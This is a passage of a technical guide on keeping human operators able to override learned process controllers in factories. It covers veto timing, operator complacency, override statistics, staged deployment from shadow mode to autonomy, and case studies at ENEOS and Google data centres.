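Suppose a machine makes a part every ten seconds and an operator needs two minutes to decide whether to approve a proposed correction. If the correction is right, waiting for approval lets 12 more bad parts through. If it is wrong, applying it at once spoils 12 good parts before the operator reverses it. When the two losses are equal, waiting for approval is cheaper only if more than half of the proposed corrections are wrong, and nobody should use a model with that error rate. But if a wrong correction costs 20 times as much as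 a late one, waiting is cheaper once about 5% of them are wrong.

A veto window has to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones. Suppose half of an operator's responses take longer than 65 seconds and one in 20 takes longer than 150 seconds. A 65-second window would let half of the wrong corrections through, even if the operator would have refused them all. A 150-second window would let one in 20 through, but it would delay every right correction by 150 seconds unless the operator could approve it early.

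### A time budget for two processes

An override can prevent a defect only if the person finishes using it before the defect becomes permanent. The person needs time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The table gives illustrative times for two processes. In one, a 3D printer covers each layer of a small part after 20 seconds. In the other, a chip plant measures a batch of wafers and starts the next batch three hours later.

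| Step | Small 3D print | Wafer batches |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Understand | 30 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Decide | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Act | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total | 45 seconds | 80 minutes |
| Time until the defect is permanent | 20 seconds | 180 minutes |

By the time the operator of the 3D printer acts, two more layers cover the defect. Approval or a veto would come too late for the defective layer, so the system has to correct the defect on its own, within limits, or pause the print. A pause gives the operator time but can cause new defects, such as the strings of plastic left on parts when printing paused between layers for GPT-4o to inspect them.

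Approval fits into the wafer schedule with 100 minutes to spare. But if the proposal arrives at night and the engineer doesn't see it for two hours, the four steps take the whole 180 minutes. The plant therefore has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. For example, it could let small corrections go ahead and hold the next batch if the proposed correction is large.

Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, timed 20 chemical engineering students as they handled two faults in a simulated chemical plant, using a diagnostic tool that gave them the likely cause. When the tool was right, they took an average of 64 seconds from the first alarm to the corrective action for one fault and 68 for the other. When it was wrong, they took 141 and 174 seconds. A lap at the target speed takes 120 seconds on the large printer in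 the earlier cooling example, so an operator with these times could step in within one lap only if the diagnosis was right. The time budget has to use the longer times, because people need the override most when the model is wrong.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a similar distinction for process plants. People can take over if they have several minutes to work out what is happening, but a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response.

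Earlier warnings can give people more time to respond. Ford (2026) reports in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that a Honeywell tool predicted potential alarms up to ten minutes ahead at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas. Ford works for Honeywell and gives no rate of false predictions.

### Stopping the line instead of correcting it

A factory can also gain time by stopping production. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* describes a plant in LaFayette, Georgia, owned by GE Appliances, where cameras look for assembly mistakes. If a camera spots an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music to call people over. The system changes no process settings, so it cannot make a harmful correction. (No change of setting would replace a gasket anyway.)

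The disadvantage is the cost of the stop, which GE Appliances puts at $300 to $500 a minute for one assembly line. A three-minute stop therefore costs $900 to $1,500. Only about one in three alarms from the detector in the earlier example was real, so the factory would pay roughly $2,700 to $4,500 in lost time for each real defect it caught. That is reasonable if the same mistake would otherwise affect hundreds of ovens, but not for a small scratch. Stopping only part of a line may cost less if the neighbouring stations have parts in reserve.

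Suppose an automatic correction avoids the three-minute stop, but one correction in 20 does harm. Stopping is then cheaper only if a harmful correction costs more than about $18,000 to $30,000. A factory that doesn't know how often its corrections do harm can't make this comparison, which is a reason to stop the line at first instead of correcting automatically.

### What monitoring does to an operator

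Bainbridge argued that automation can add to human operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers install a controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working. The controller can weigh more measurements than the operator can, and do it faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Even that requires attention, and Bainbridge cites experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

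Operators also lose practice. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Knowing how much to adjust and when is a skill that fades without use. After a year of only watching, a once-skilled operator may therefore make another bad correction when trying to fix the system's.

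People who take over also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over within a minute has much less information to act on.

A recent experiment supports part of this argument. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues gave people automated help with simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had been working with less automation resolved it faster than those who had been working with more.

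Reliable automation can make people check less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research linking highly reliable systems to inadequate monitoring by both experts and novices. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people relied too heavily on AI recommendations, especially in difficult decisions, and that this overreliance grew with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread out.

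A better model can therefore weaken the override. Suppose 5% of a model's corrections are wrong and operators catch 80% of those, so 1% of all corrections are uncaught mistakes. An improved model is wrong only 1% of the time, but operators now catch only 30% of its mistakes. Uncaught mistakes fall only to 0.7% of all corrections, although the model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

### Wrong diagnoses and too many alarms

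Ung's experiment tested whether people would reject a bad diagnosis. After a warning that the AI could make mistakes, each student received one correct and one incorrect diagnosis. The tool showed its confidence and could highlight the alarms behind its diagnosis. The students could have worked out the true cause from the alarms and readings on their screens, but 85% followed the wrong diagnosis. They reported less trust in the tool when it was wrong, so a questionnaire about trust would not have measured how much they depended on it.

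The students were new to the simulator, and a member of the research team secretly operated the "AI", so experienced operators with a real tool might do better. Because only 20 people took part, the true share could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. In an earlier experiment, however, Ung found that a tool with correct diagnoses made students more aware of what was happening in the plant, especially when the alarms did not clearly indicate the cause.

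Both of Ung's faults produced an alarm flood, in which one fault sets off more alarms than a person can process. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied what helps in this situation. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a basic alarm system, and a second had alarms sorted by priority. A third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected the fault early and suggested recovery steps.

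During the two simpler faults, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster than people who had the same display without it. During the hardest fault, which caused an alarm flood, the AI gave no clear benefit, but sorting the alarms by priority reduced errors.

The data do not establish which arrangement was best in the flood, because two statistical models rank them differently. In one, the chance of success was 22% with basic alarms, 52% with sorted alarms, 36% with on-screen procedures and 31% with the AI. In the other, the figures were 31%, 38%, 43% and 45%, in the same order, so the AI group moved from second worst to best. In both models, the number of alarms was one of the two strongest predictors of error. This may be partly because mistakes cause further alarms, but the link is still a good reason not to add an alarm for every correction.

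### When an override improves the result

People also make harmful corrections. At the General Electric polymer plant, the product was less consistent when skilled operators controlled the process than when a feedback formula did. The fair comparison for a learned controller is therefore with the measured performance of the people who would otherwise do the job, not with an ideal operator.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) measured how workers at a Siemens factory used an AI's advice. Each of 48 workers inspected 200 images of electronic products, taking about five seconds per image. They all saw the AI's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had found a possible defect. Accuracy, averaged over good and defective products, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with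 the heatmap. The AI reached 95.6% on its own, so workers who saw only its score made the results less accurate.

A short calculation shows when an override helps. Let $x$ be the share of the model's proposals that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong proposals that people block, and $b$ the share of right proposals that they block by mistake. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the override reduces the total when $xc > (1-x)b$, or

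$$x > \frac{b}{b+c}$$

In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw only the AI's score overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions and 6.5% of its right ones. At those rates, overrides would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than 7.0% of the time. Workers who also saw a heatmap overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions and 1.4% of the right ones, which lowers that threshold to 1.4%. If a wrong correction costs ten times as much as blocking a right one, the thresholds fall to about 0.75% without the heatmap and 0.14% with it.

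These were inspection decisions, and a correction may be harder to judge because its effect hasn't happened yet. The heatmap's effect also varied by task. When Senoner and colleagues asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in X-rays, those with a heatmap were more accurate overall but overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without one.

A factory can measure how accurate its own operators are unaided by giving them recorded cases without showing them the model's proposals. It can compare their decisions with those of the model alone and of operators who see the proposals. The cases need known causes, such as faults engineers created on purpose. If people are right 88% of the time and the model 95%, separate samples of about 250 cases each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

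### What an operator needs to take over

The display should show the evidence, the proposed change, any earlier changes still taking effect, and the time left to respond. On the large printer, it could show a thermal image with the cold plastic marked, a proposed increase in speed from 40 to 49 millimetres per second, and the expected temperature rise of about 12 °C. If the controller raised the speed to 40 only a minute ago, the display should also show that this change will take another two minutes to have its full effect. The operator may then refuse the new proposal because the previous correction has not had time to work. The display should also show, next to the countdown, what will happen if nobody responds.

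More explanation does not always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays for people checking an AI agent that used a web browser. The final design helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right when they used the new design. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A factory should therefore test a display by counting the bad corrections people miss, not by asking whether they find the display convincing.

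The operator also needs more choices than accepting or refusing a correction. For air traffic controllers, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists accepting a recommendation, overriding it, modifying it, asking someone else to verify it, and temporarily disabling the function. Without the option to modify a correction, an operator would have to accept or refuse one that goes in the right direction but is too large.

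Switching to manual control should not itself disturb the process. Suppose the controller has raised a heater to 228 °C, while the manual control is still set to 215 °C from the previous shift. If pressing the "manual" button restores the old value, the heater starts cooling toward 215 °C while the operator is trying to understand a fault. Manual control should start from the current setting, and the software should cancel any commands still waiting to run.

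Returning to automatic control needs the same care. The run-to-run controller described earlier calculates each setting as $u = (T-a)/b$, where $T$ is the target, $a$ the estimated offset and $b$ the sensitivity. If the operator has been using a setting $u_m$, the software should first change the estimate to

$$a = T - b\,u_m$$

so that the controller continues from the same setting. In the film example, the target was 100 nanometres and the sensitivity 2 nanometres per second. If the operator has changed the deposition time to 52 seconds, the new estimate is −4 and the controller starts at 52. With its old estimate of 1.2, it would jump to 49.4 seconds and undo the operator's change.

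Operators need the authority to stop a machine without fear of punishment. By GE Appliances' figures, a five-minute stop costs $1,500 to $2,500, and everyone can see who caused it. A missed defect may cost more, but the factory may never trace it to the person who let it pass. If a stop costs $2,000 and a missed defect costs $20,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real defect is above 10%. Just above that threshold, almost nine in ten justified stops will turn out to be false alarms.

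The limits of the system's authority should be equally clear. Ford describes a pilot project at a Borouge plant in which an AI agent corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Ford calls for explicit rules about what such a system may recommend, what it may carry out and when people take precedence.

Bainbridge suggests that operators practise by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, by training on a simulator. Drills should include convincing but wrong proposals, as in Ung's experiment, and trainers should record how many the operators catch and how long they take. If operators catch 27 out of 30, their true success rate could still be as low as about 73%. Trainers should use a simulator or recorded cases, because Bainbridge warns that adding artificial failures to a working system would destroy operators' trust in it. No simulator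 can include unknown faults, so operators also need to practise general strategies, such as checking an independent gauge or returning to the last confirmed settings.

### Why override rates can mislead

A falling override rate does not necessarily mean that the model is improving. The Siemens results show that a better display can lower the rate while the model stays the same. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 50 are wrong. At the rates Senoner and colleagues measured, workers with only the score would overrule about 105 predictions, including 43 of the wrong ones. Workers with the heatmap would overrule only about 62, but these would include about 48 of the wrong ones.

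A low override rate can also mean that people have stopped checking. In Ung's experiment, only 15% of the students rejected a diagnosis that was wrong every time.

The share of proposals that people should refuse can rise even when the model improves. Suppose people review all 1,000 of a model's proposals, and 50 are wrong. After an update, only 40 in 1,000 are wrong, and the system acts alone on the 800 in which it is most confident. If only two of those 800 are wrong, then 38 of the 200 that people still review are wrong. The share they should refuse has risen from 5% to 19%.

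*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate and often judge reliance by whether the AI's suggestion was right. For example, they may call reliance excessive when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that a person's agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced their decision. If there is time, the system can ask for the operator's diagnosis before displaying the model's.

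For each proposal, the log should record what the operator saw, what they chose and why, and how long they took. During production, it is enough for operators to pick from a short list of reasons, such as "the sensor looks wrong", "I have already adjusted this" or "I had no time to check". If operators often choose the last reason, the time budget is too short. They will give honest reasons only if managers do not use the log to punish them.

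The log cannot record what a refused correction would have done. Engineers can partly fill this gap by asking an expert to review a random sample of accepted and refused proposals, using later measurements of the parts but without knowing what the operator chose. Suppose the expert finds that operators blocked 15 of 20 wrong corrections and 10 of 400 right ones. The override rate, about 6%, is not enough to judge whether the override helped. It prevented 15 mistakes and caused 10, so it was worth having if the two kinds of mistake do about equal harm.

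## Introducing automatic correction in stages and watching it afterwards

A factory can learn a good deal about how often a controller's corrections do harm before giving it full authority, usually by increasing that authority in stages. Each stage tests something the previous one could not, and keeps the damage from a failure small until there is more evidence that the controller is reliable.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order: offline tests, stress tests in a simulator, shadow mode, a limited live trial, and full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the rollback to the previous controller. In shadow mode, the model runs on live data and the software records its proposed corrections without carrying them out. The table adapts this order to a correction loop, with example criteria.

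| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Advance when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Whether proposals make sense in situations that really occurred | What a different setting would have done | Proposals go the right way on faults with known causes |
| Simulation | How the loop behaves over many corrections, including dangerous faults | Effects that the simulator leaves out | The loop stays within limits at the longest delay and highest sensitivity |
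| Shadow mode | Whether data, timing and proposals hold up on today's line | How the process responds to the proposals | Engineers can explain every unusual proposal, across all materials and shifts |
| Advice | What happens after the proposals that operators choose to follow | What the others would have done | Followed proposals help, and experts find no serious mistakes among the rest |
| Approved corrections | Whether the machine carries out the exact command and the product responds as predicted | How the loop behaves at full speed with nobody filtering it | Measured effects match the predictions |
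| Autonomous action on one machine, within narrow limits | How the loop behaves by itself | Rare failures and differences between machines | Enough independent corrections pass without harm |
| Wider use | How machines, sites and products differ | Failures too rare for the trial to catch | Each new machine passes a trial of its own |

A failure should send the controller back to the earliest stage that could have revealed it. If an approved correction moves the product the wrong way, the model of the process is wrong, and engineers need to return to experiments and simulation rather than collect more approvals. If a camera connection fails in shadow mode, they can repair it and restart the count at that stage.

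### Replay and simulation

In a replay, engineers feed the model measurements from past production and compare its proposals with what the operators or the old controller did. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a version called "advisor mode". At each step of a real past batch, the controller receives the recorded state, proposes a setting and predicts how the process would respond. The next state also comes from the record, so a bad proposal has no consequences. However, the predicted improvement comes from the controller's own model, so if that model has the sign of an effect wrong, as in the earlier moulding example, the replay will show an improvement that the machine would not deliver.

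A model can even do well in a replay while ignoring the settings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for the water chillers at two large sites. The past data came from a rule-based controller that had kept many settings constant, so models trained on that data often predicted from the state alone. Their average error looked good, but a controller cannot use such a model to choose between settings, because the model predicts the same result for all of them.

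The team responded with a few dozen tests based on expert knowledge and past data. Each test changed one setting, held everything else fixed and compared the model's predicted effect with the expected one. For example, running two chillers instead of one should take more energy at a low cooling load and less at a high one. The team decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average result on these tests, and sometimes accepted a larger prediction error to improve that result. A factory could test its own models the same way, provided it knows the true effects from deliberate experiments.

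Unlike a replay, a simulation includes how the process responds to corrections. It can reveal oscillation, and engineers can include faults that would be too dangerous to create on the line. They then decide whether the simulated results are good enough for a live trial.

### How DEPLOY-RL sorts controllers

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical gate for this decision. The gate assesses a controller trained by reinforcement learning and returns one of three results: deploy, reject or abstain. If the result is abstain, a fallback controller runs the process.

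Engineers first write a "deployment contract" that specifies the conditions the controller must handle, such as sensor noise, delay and drift, and how likely each is. Every simulated run gets a score of at most 1, which falls if the controller breaks limits, does very badly in its worst cases or recovers slowly. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, and a controller counts as unsafe if more than 5% of its runs under the specified conditions fail.

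The gate then works in three steps:

1. A statistical model of the score chooses which conditions to simulate next. It favours conditions where the score is probably close to 0.8, where it is uncertain, or which the contract makes likely.
2. A neural network converts the results into an estimated risk $r$.
3. Conformal prediction supplies a safety margin $q$, based on how far the network underestimated the risk of 500 other controllers that engineers had already assessed in separate simulations.

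The gate approves the controller if its estimated risk $r$ plus the margin $q$ is at most 5%, rejects it if $r$ alone exceeds 5%, and otherwise abstains. With a margin of 2 percentage points, it would approve a controller with an estimated risk of 1%, abstain at 4% and reject at 8%.

Jang and colleagues tested the DEPLOY-RL gate on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, a "deep ensemble" gate that combines several neural networks. DEPLOY-RL also gave a definite answer for more controllers (88.6%, compared with 79.8%) and needed about half as many simulated runs. Without the option to abstain, 16.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe.

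Abstaining is only as safe as the fallback controller. In the same tests, a conventional feedback controller failed in 22.3% of deployments and a cautious model-based controller failed in 11.2%. DEPLOY-RL's fallback is a stricter version of the model-based controller.

The guarantee is weaker than a reader might infer from the 4.4%. It limits the probability that the next controller is both unsafe and approved to 10%. As with the conformal sets described earlier, the error rate among approved cases can be higher. If the gate approved 400 of 1,000 controllers, as many as 100 of those 400 (25%) could be unsafe. The guarantee also requires the new controller to come from the same source as the 500 used to set the margin. Picking the best of several candidates, as the Liveline system does, breaks this assumption.

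The network has to estimate the probability that a controller is unsafe, not its failure rate, because the margin calculation compares $r$ with 1 for an unsafe controller and 0 for a safe one. Suppose an unsafe controller fails in 6% of runs and the network estimates exactly 6%. The calculation treats this estimate as 94 percentage points too low, even though it matches the failure rate. If 50 of the 500 controllers have errors that large, the margin becomes so wide that the gate can't approve anything.

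All of this holds only under the conditions in the contract and in the simulator. When conditions differed by 10% from those specified, 7.2% of approved controllers were unsafe. When they differed by 30%, 19.4% were unsafe, or 9.2% if engineers kept updating the margin with recent data. Jang and colleagues recommend combining the gate with shadow mode.

### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode exposes the model to problems that a simulator rarely includes, such as measurements that arrive out of order, a lamp that someone has replaced, or a product that was not in the training data. It also shows how often the model would act on a process that needs no correction.

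In shadow mode, however, the process never responds to the proposals, so even years of it would not reveal a controller that overcorrects. The earlier controller had a gain of 0.8, a delay of two parts and no memory of its own corrections. When a shift makes the parts 10 micrometres too thick, it proposes to remove 8. In shadow mode nothing changes, so the next part is also 10 too thick and it proposes 8 again. A reviewer would judge every proposal sensible in direction and size. If the same controller ran the machine, it would apply all of them, and the errors would swing to −15.6 and then +21.5 micrometres.

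Engineers can learn a little more from this stage by testing how well the model predicts the effects of the changes operators make. If operators also make a few small random changes, the test does not depend on their reasons for acting.

*BALLAST* (2026) proposes numerical criteria for phasing in software that keeps changing a plant's settings to make the plant harder to attack. The software would spend 14 days in shadow mode and advance only if the error of its digital twin had stayed below a set level for seven days in a row. For the next 14 days it would keep twice the usual distance from the operating limits and act half as often. A single violation would return the plant to fixed settings, and full operation would require 5,000 cycles without one. At the fastest permitted rate, one change every four minutes, 14 days contain 5,040 cycles, so reaching 5,000 would take almost the whole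 period. There are no results from a plant yet.

### Letting people carry out the corrections

The advice stage is the first in which proposed corrections can affect the process. Its results cover only the proposals operators follow, which are mostly the ones they agree with. Suppose operators follow 90 out of 100 proposals and two of those do harm. The harm rate appears to be about 2%, but if the ten ignored proposals would all have done harm, the true rate is 12%. The expert review of refused proposals described earlier is therefore needed at this stage too.

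Approved corrections test the connection to the machine, the limits and the size of the response. The software should record the predicted effect of each correction before it sends the command, so that nobody can adjust the prediction afterwards.

Operators' agreement is a doubtful criterion by itself. Gu and colleagues use a score to choose between control policies for the Liveline system, and half its weight goes to how closely a policy's settings match the ones operators used. When the score left this out for six months at one plant, operators overrode 23% of the policies that had met all the accuracy and stability thresholds (only three or four policies, since the plant evaluated 15). Including it may reduce overrides, but it also favours a policy that repeats the operators' mistakes over one that improves on their practice.

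### How many harmless corrections are enough

Suppose a controller makes $n$ independent corrections and none does harm. The highest rate of harmful corrections still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or approximately} \qquad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

If a trial of 300 corrections causes no harm, the true rate of harmful corrections could still be about 1%, because a controller with that rate would get through 300 corrections without harm about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 corrections without harm. If one correction in the trial does harm, it takes about 470 corrections, rather than about 300, to show that the rate is below 1%.

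The costs determine which limit a factory needs. If a correction saves €20 on average and a harmful one costs €5,000, automatic correction loses money once more than 0.4% of corrections do harm. The trial then needs about 750 corrections without harm.

Corrections made on the same day, with the same material and tool, are not independent. If the 300 corrections came from ten batches of material, and the controller either works on a whole batch or doesn't, the trial contains only ten independent cases, and up to 26% of batches could still cause trouble. In that case, covering more batches, tools and seasons is more useful than making more corrections.

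Whether a correction did harm depends on what would have happened without it, so the trial also needs a comparison. Luo and colleagues ran the chillers with their learned controller and the old one on alternate days for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each handover, when the effects of the previous controller could linger, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

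A factory can alternate between controllers in the same way. Suppose its daily scrap rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 points. It would need about 44 days under each controller, or about three months in all.

The first autonomous trial also tests the limits. Before their trial, Luo and colleagues worked with the site managers on a list of 59 restrictions on settings and 24 on measured results. In operation, some restrictions conflicted so badly that they left the controller no permitted action. Others ruled out changes that the old controller made routinely. Engineers may loosen the limits to fix such errors, but this changes what the controller can do, so they should restart the count of harmless corrections.

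### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR, has followed most of this sequence at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators of one distillation column had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed to do both.

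Yokogawa (2022) describes how the company, a maker of control systems, checked a controller it had trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the plant. Engineers first ran the controller on past data to see what it did when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data, where they also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.

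For 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller moved the valves itself, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing interlocks active. Operators never took over manually, and every product met its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls operators phoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it used the valves in ways they had not thought of.

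Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests. It reported that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control and that operation remained stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. In 2026, an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems.

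If failures occur at random times, 35 days without one are still compatible with an average of one every 12 days, whereas four years without one would rule out anything more frequent than about one every 16 months. The long run in routine use is therefore much stronger evidence than the 35-day test. However, the account of that run comes from the supplier and its customer, and Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support. The steam figure is also a comparison with earlier manual operation, not with alternate days.

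The accounts differ on how well the controller handles changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to Yokogawa's later account, a new, more stable version started running in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the plant's experience is not evidence that an unchanged model can handle such modifications.

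Yokogawa repeated the early stages for a different plant, a gas plant at Fadhili, Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the company built a new simulator, trained and checked several controllers, and extended their control over the gas-cleaning unit in three phases. Cook (2025) reports the use of 10 to 15% less steam and less of the chemical that absorbs the acid gas.

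### Google's move from advice to control

Cooling Google's data centres poses a control problem similar to those in factories. Google (2016) tested a model's recommendations by switching them on and off at a live data centre, and reported that they cut cooling energy by 40%. The first tests covered 1% of its servers, according to IT Pro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*. By 2018, the algorithm was managing the cooling at several data centres by itself, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

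Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the change from recommendations to autonomous control came from the operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The autonomous system acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If operators had to approve each action, they would soon do so without properly checking it.

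Google added eight safety mechanisms for the handover. For example, the controller discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the local control system checks each command again before carrying it out. Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, and Google planned to widen the range later.

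The 30% is relative to performance before AI control, so weather, server load and new equipment may have contributed to it. It is also not directly comparable with the 40% from the on-and-off tests. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what another site would save. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safety mechanisms intervened, which a factory would need to know to judge the risk.

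It is also uncertain what kind of AI this was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to it.

### When correction hides a growing fault

After release, a correction loop can make a failing machine look healthy. Suppose a heater normally runs at 60% of full power, and its heat output at any given power falls each day by 0.5% of the original value. The controller raises the power to compensate. The heater needs 75% power after 40 days and 100% after 80, but the temperature chart looks normal throughout. From day 81 the controller can't raise the power any further, and the temperature starts to fall.

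For this reason, *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* (2001) describes ways to monitor the corrections as well as the product. In the example, an alarm at 75% power would give the factory 40 days to replace the heater. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues suggest in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* that charting the settings and the product separately may make a disturbance easier to understand than combining them in one chart.

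An ordinary control chart works better for product measurements than for machine settings, because a setting that offsets tool wear is supposed to change. For the settings, engineers can compare a tool's total correction with what earlier tools needed at the same age. If earlier tools needed an average of 10 micrometres after 500 parts, with a standard deviation of 2, a tool that needs 16 is worth inspecting even if all its parts are good.

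Wear can also make the loop less stable. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes evidence that systems close to instability recover more slowly from disturbances. For example, if a controller has a gain of 0.8, no delay and an exact model, an error falls below a tenth of its original size within two parts. If the machine becomes twice as sensitive to corrections as it is in the model, this takes five parts, and at 2.25 times it takes 11. At 2.5 times the loop is unstable. Engineers can therefore make a small, known change at regular intervals and count how many parts the loop takes to remove it. A rising count is a reason to lower the gain, although it does not show exactly when the loop will fail.

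Neither chart covers properties that the loop does not measure. To check those, the factory needs to test randomly chosen parts, including ones the model classifies as good, on instruments that the controller does not use. If it tests 20 parts a day and an unnoticed defect begins to affect 2% of production, it has a 95% chance of finding an example within about eight days. If it tests only the parts that the model flags, it could miss the defect indefinitely.

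### How a controller changes its own training data

Retraining a model on data collected while corrections were being made can cause it to stop making corrections that are still needed. Suppose a certain pattern in the sensor data leads to a defect 80% of the time if nobody acts. The controller recognises the pattern and corrects the process, and only 8% of the parts are then defective. If an engineer retrains the model on these records without including the corrections as an input, the new model will predict a defect rate of 8% for that pattern. If the controller acts only when the predicted rate is above 20%, it will no longer correct the process, and the defect rate will return to 80%.

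Recording every correction is necessary but not enough, because if the controller always acts on the pattern, the records don't show what happens without a correction. The factory can find out by leaving a small, random share of cases uncorrected. In the example, leaving ten cases uncorrected would mean about seven extra defective parts. If eight of the ten turned out defective, the factory could be 95% confident that the true defect rate without correction was above 49%, far above the threshold.

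Skipping a correction is acceptable only when doing so cannot hurt anyone or damage the machine, and when the factory can catch the part before it reaches a customer. The software has to choose at random which corrections to skip. If operators choose, they will tend to pick the mildest cases, and the model will learn that the pattern is less serious than it is. In a run-to-run process, the factory also has to resume correction before the error spreads to many more parts.

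Data from a learned controller can be better for training than older records if the controller varies its settings. Luo and colleagues, who tested a learned controller in a building, had about ten times as much data from the earlier rule-based controller but trained only on data from their own. Their controller was designed to try actions whose effects were uncertain, whereas the rule-based one had changed several settings together, which made it hard to separate the effect of each. Trying uncertain settings is easier to justify in a building than on a production line, where each trial may spoil a part.

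### Withdrawing a model and releasing a new one

Some events justify withdrawing automatic correction at once, such as a command outside the limits reaching the machine, the loss of an independent measurement, or a response in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Others justify it only after they have happened a certain number of times. Suppose the factory accepts harm from 0.3% of corrections and withdraws the controller after four harmful corrections in any set of 300. A controller that meets the standard would be withdrawn by chance in about 1% of sets, while one that does harm 2% of the time would be withdrawn in about 85%. The factory should choose these numbers before release, when nobody yet has an interest in keeping the controller running.

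The withdrawn model can keep running in shadow mode while engineers look for the cause. Returning to the previous model may not be safe, since it may never have been trained on data from the current material or tooling. The staff at Yokkaichi plan to return to their current model if its replacement does not work, which is reasonable as long as the current model still suits the plant.

A retrained model can fail in ways the old one did not, so it needs the same treatment as any other new release. The Liveline system checks weekly whether its models need retraining because performance has fallen, equipment has changed or enough new data has accumulated. A retrained model must outperform the current one and meet fixed thresholds on recorded production runs. Gu and colleagues report that 78% pass, so the check keeps more than one in five out of production. But models that pass are deployed directly,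 so the production line is the first place they are tested on the real process, with the fallback controller running alongside.

At the reported rate of 3.2 retraining cycles per product each quarter, each product goes through about ten new models a year, so a year without incidents is better evidence for the release procedure than for any one model. Each model is in use for only about five weeks, which is too short for most lines to collect 3,000 independent corrections.

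A factory that has to retrain this often can keep most of the controller fixed. For example, it might update only the estimated offset and leave unchanged the parts that determine the direction and maximum size of a correction. The evidence already collected on those parts remains relevant, so the new version needs a shorter trial. A change to the sensitivity, the limits or the set of inputs requires the full sequence of stages.

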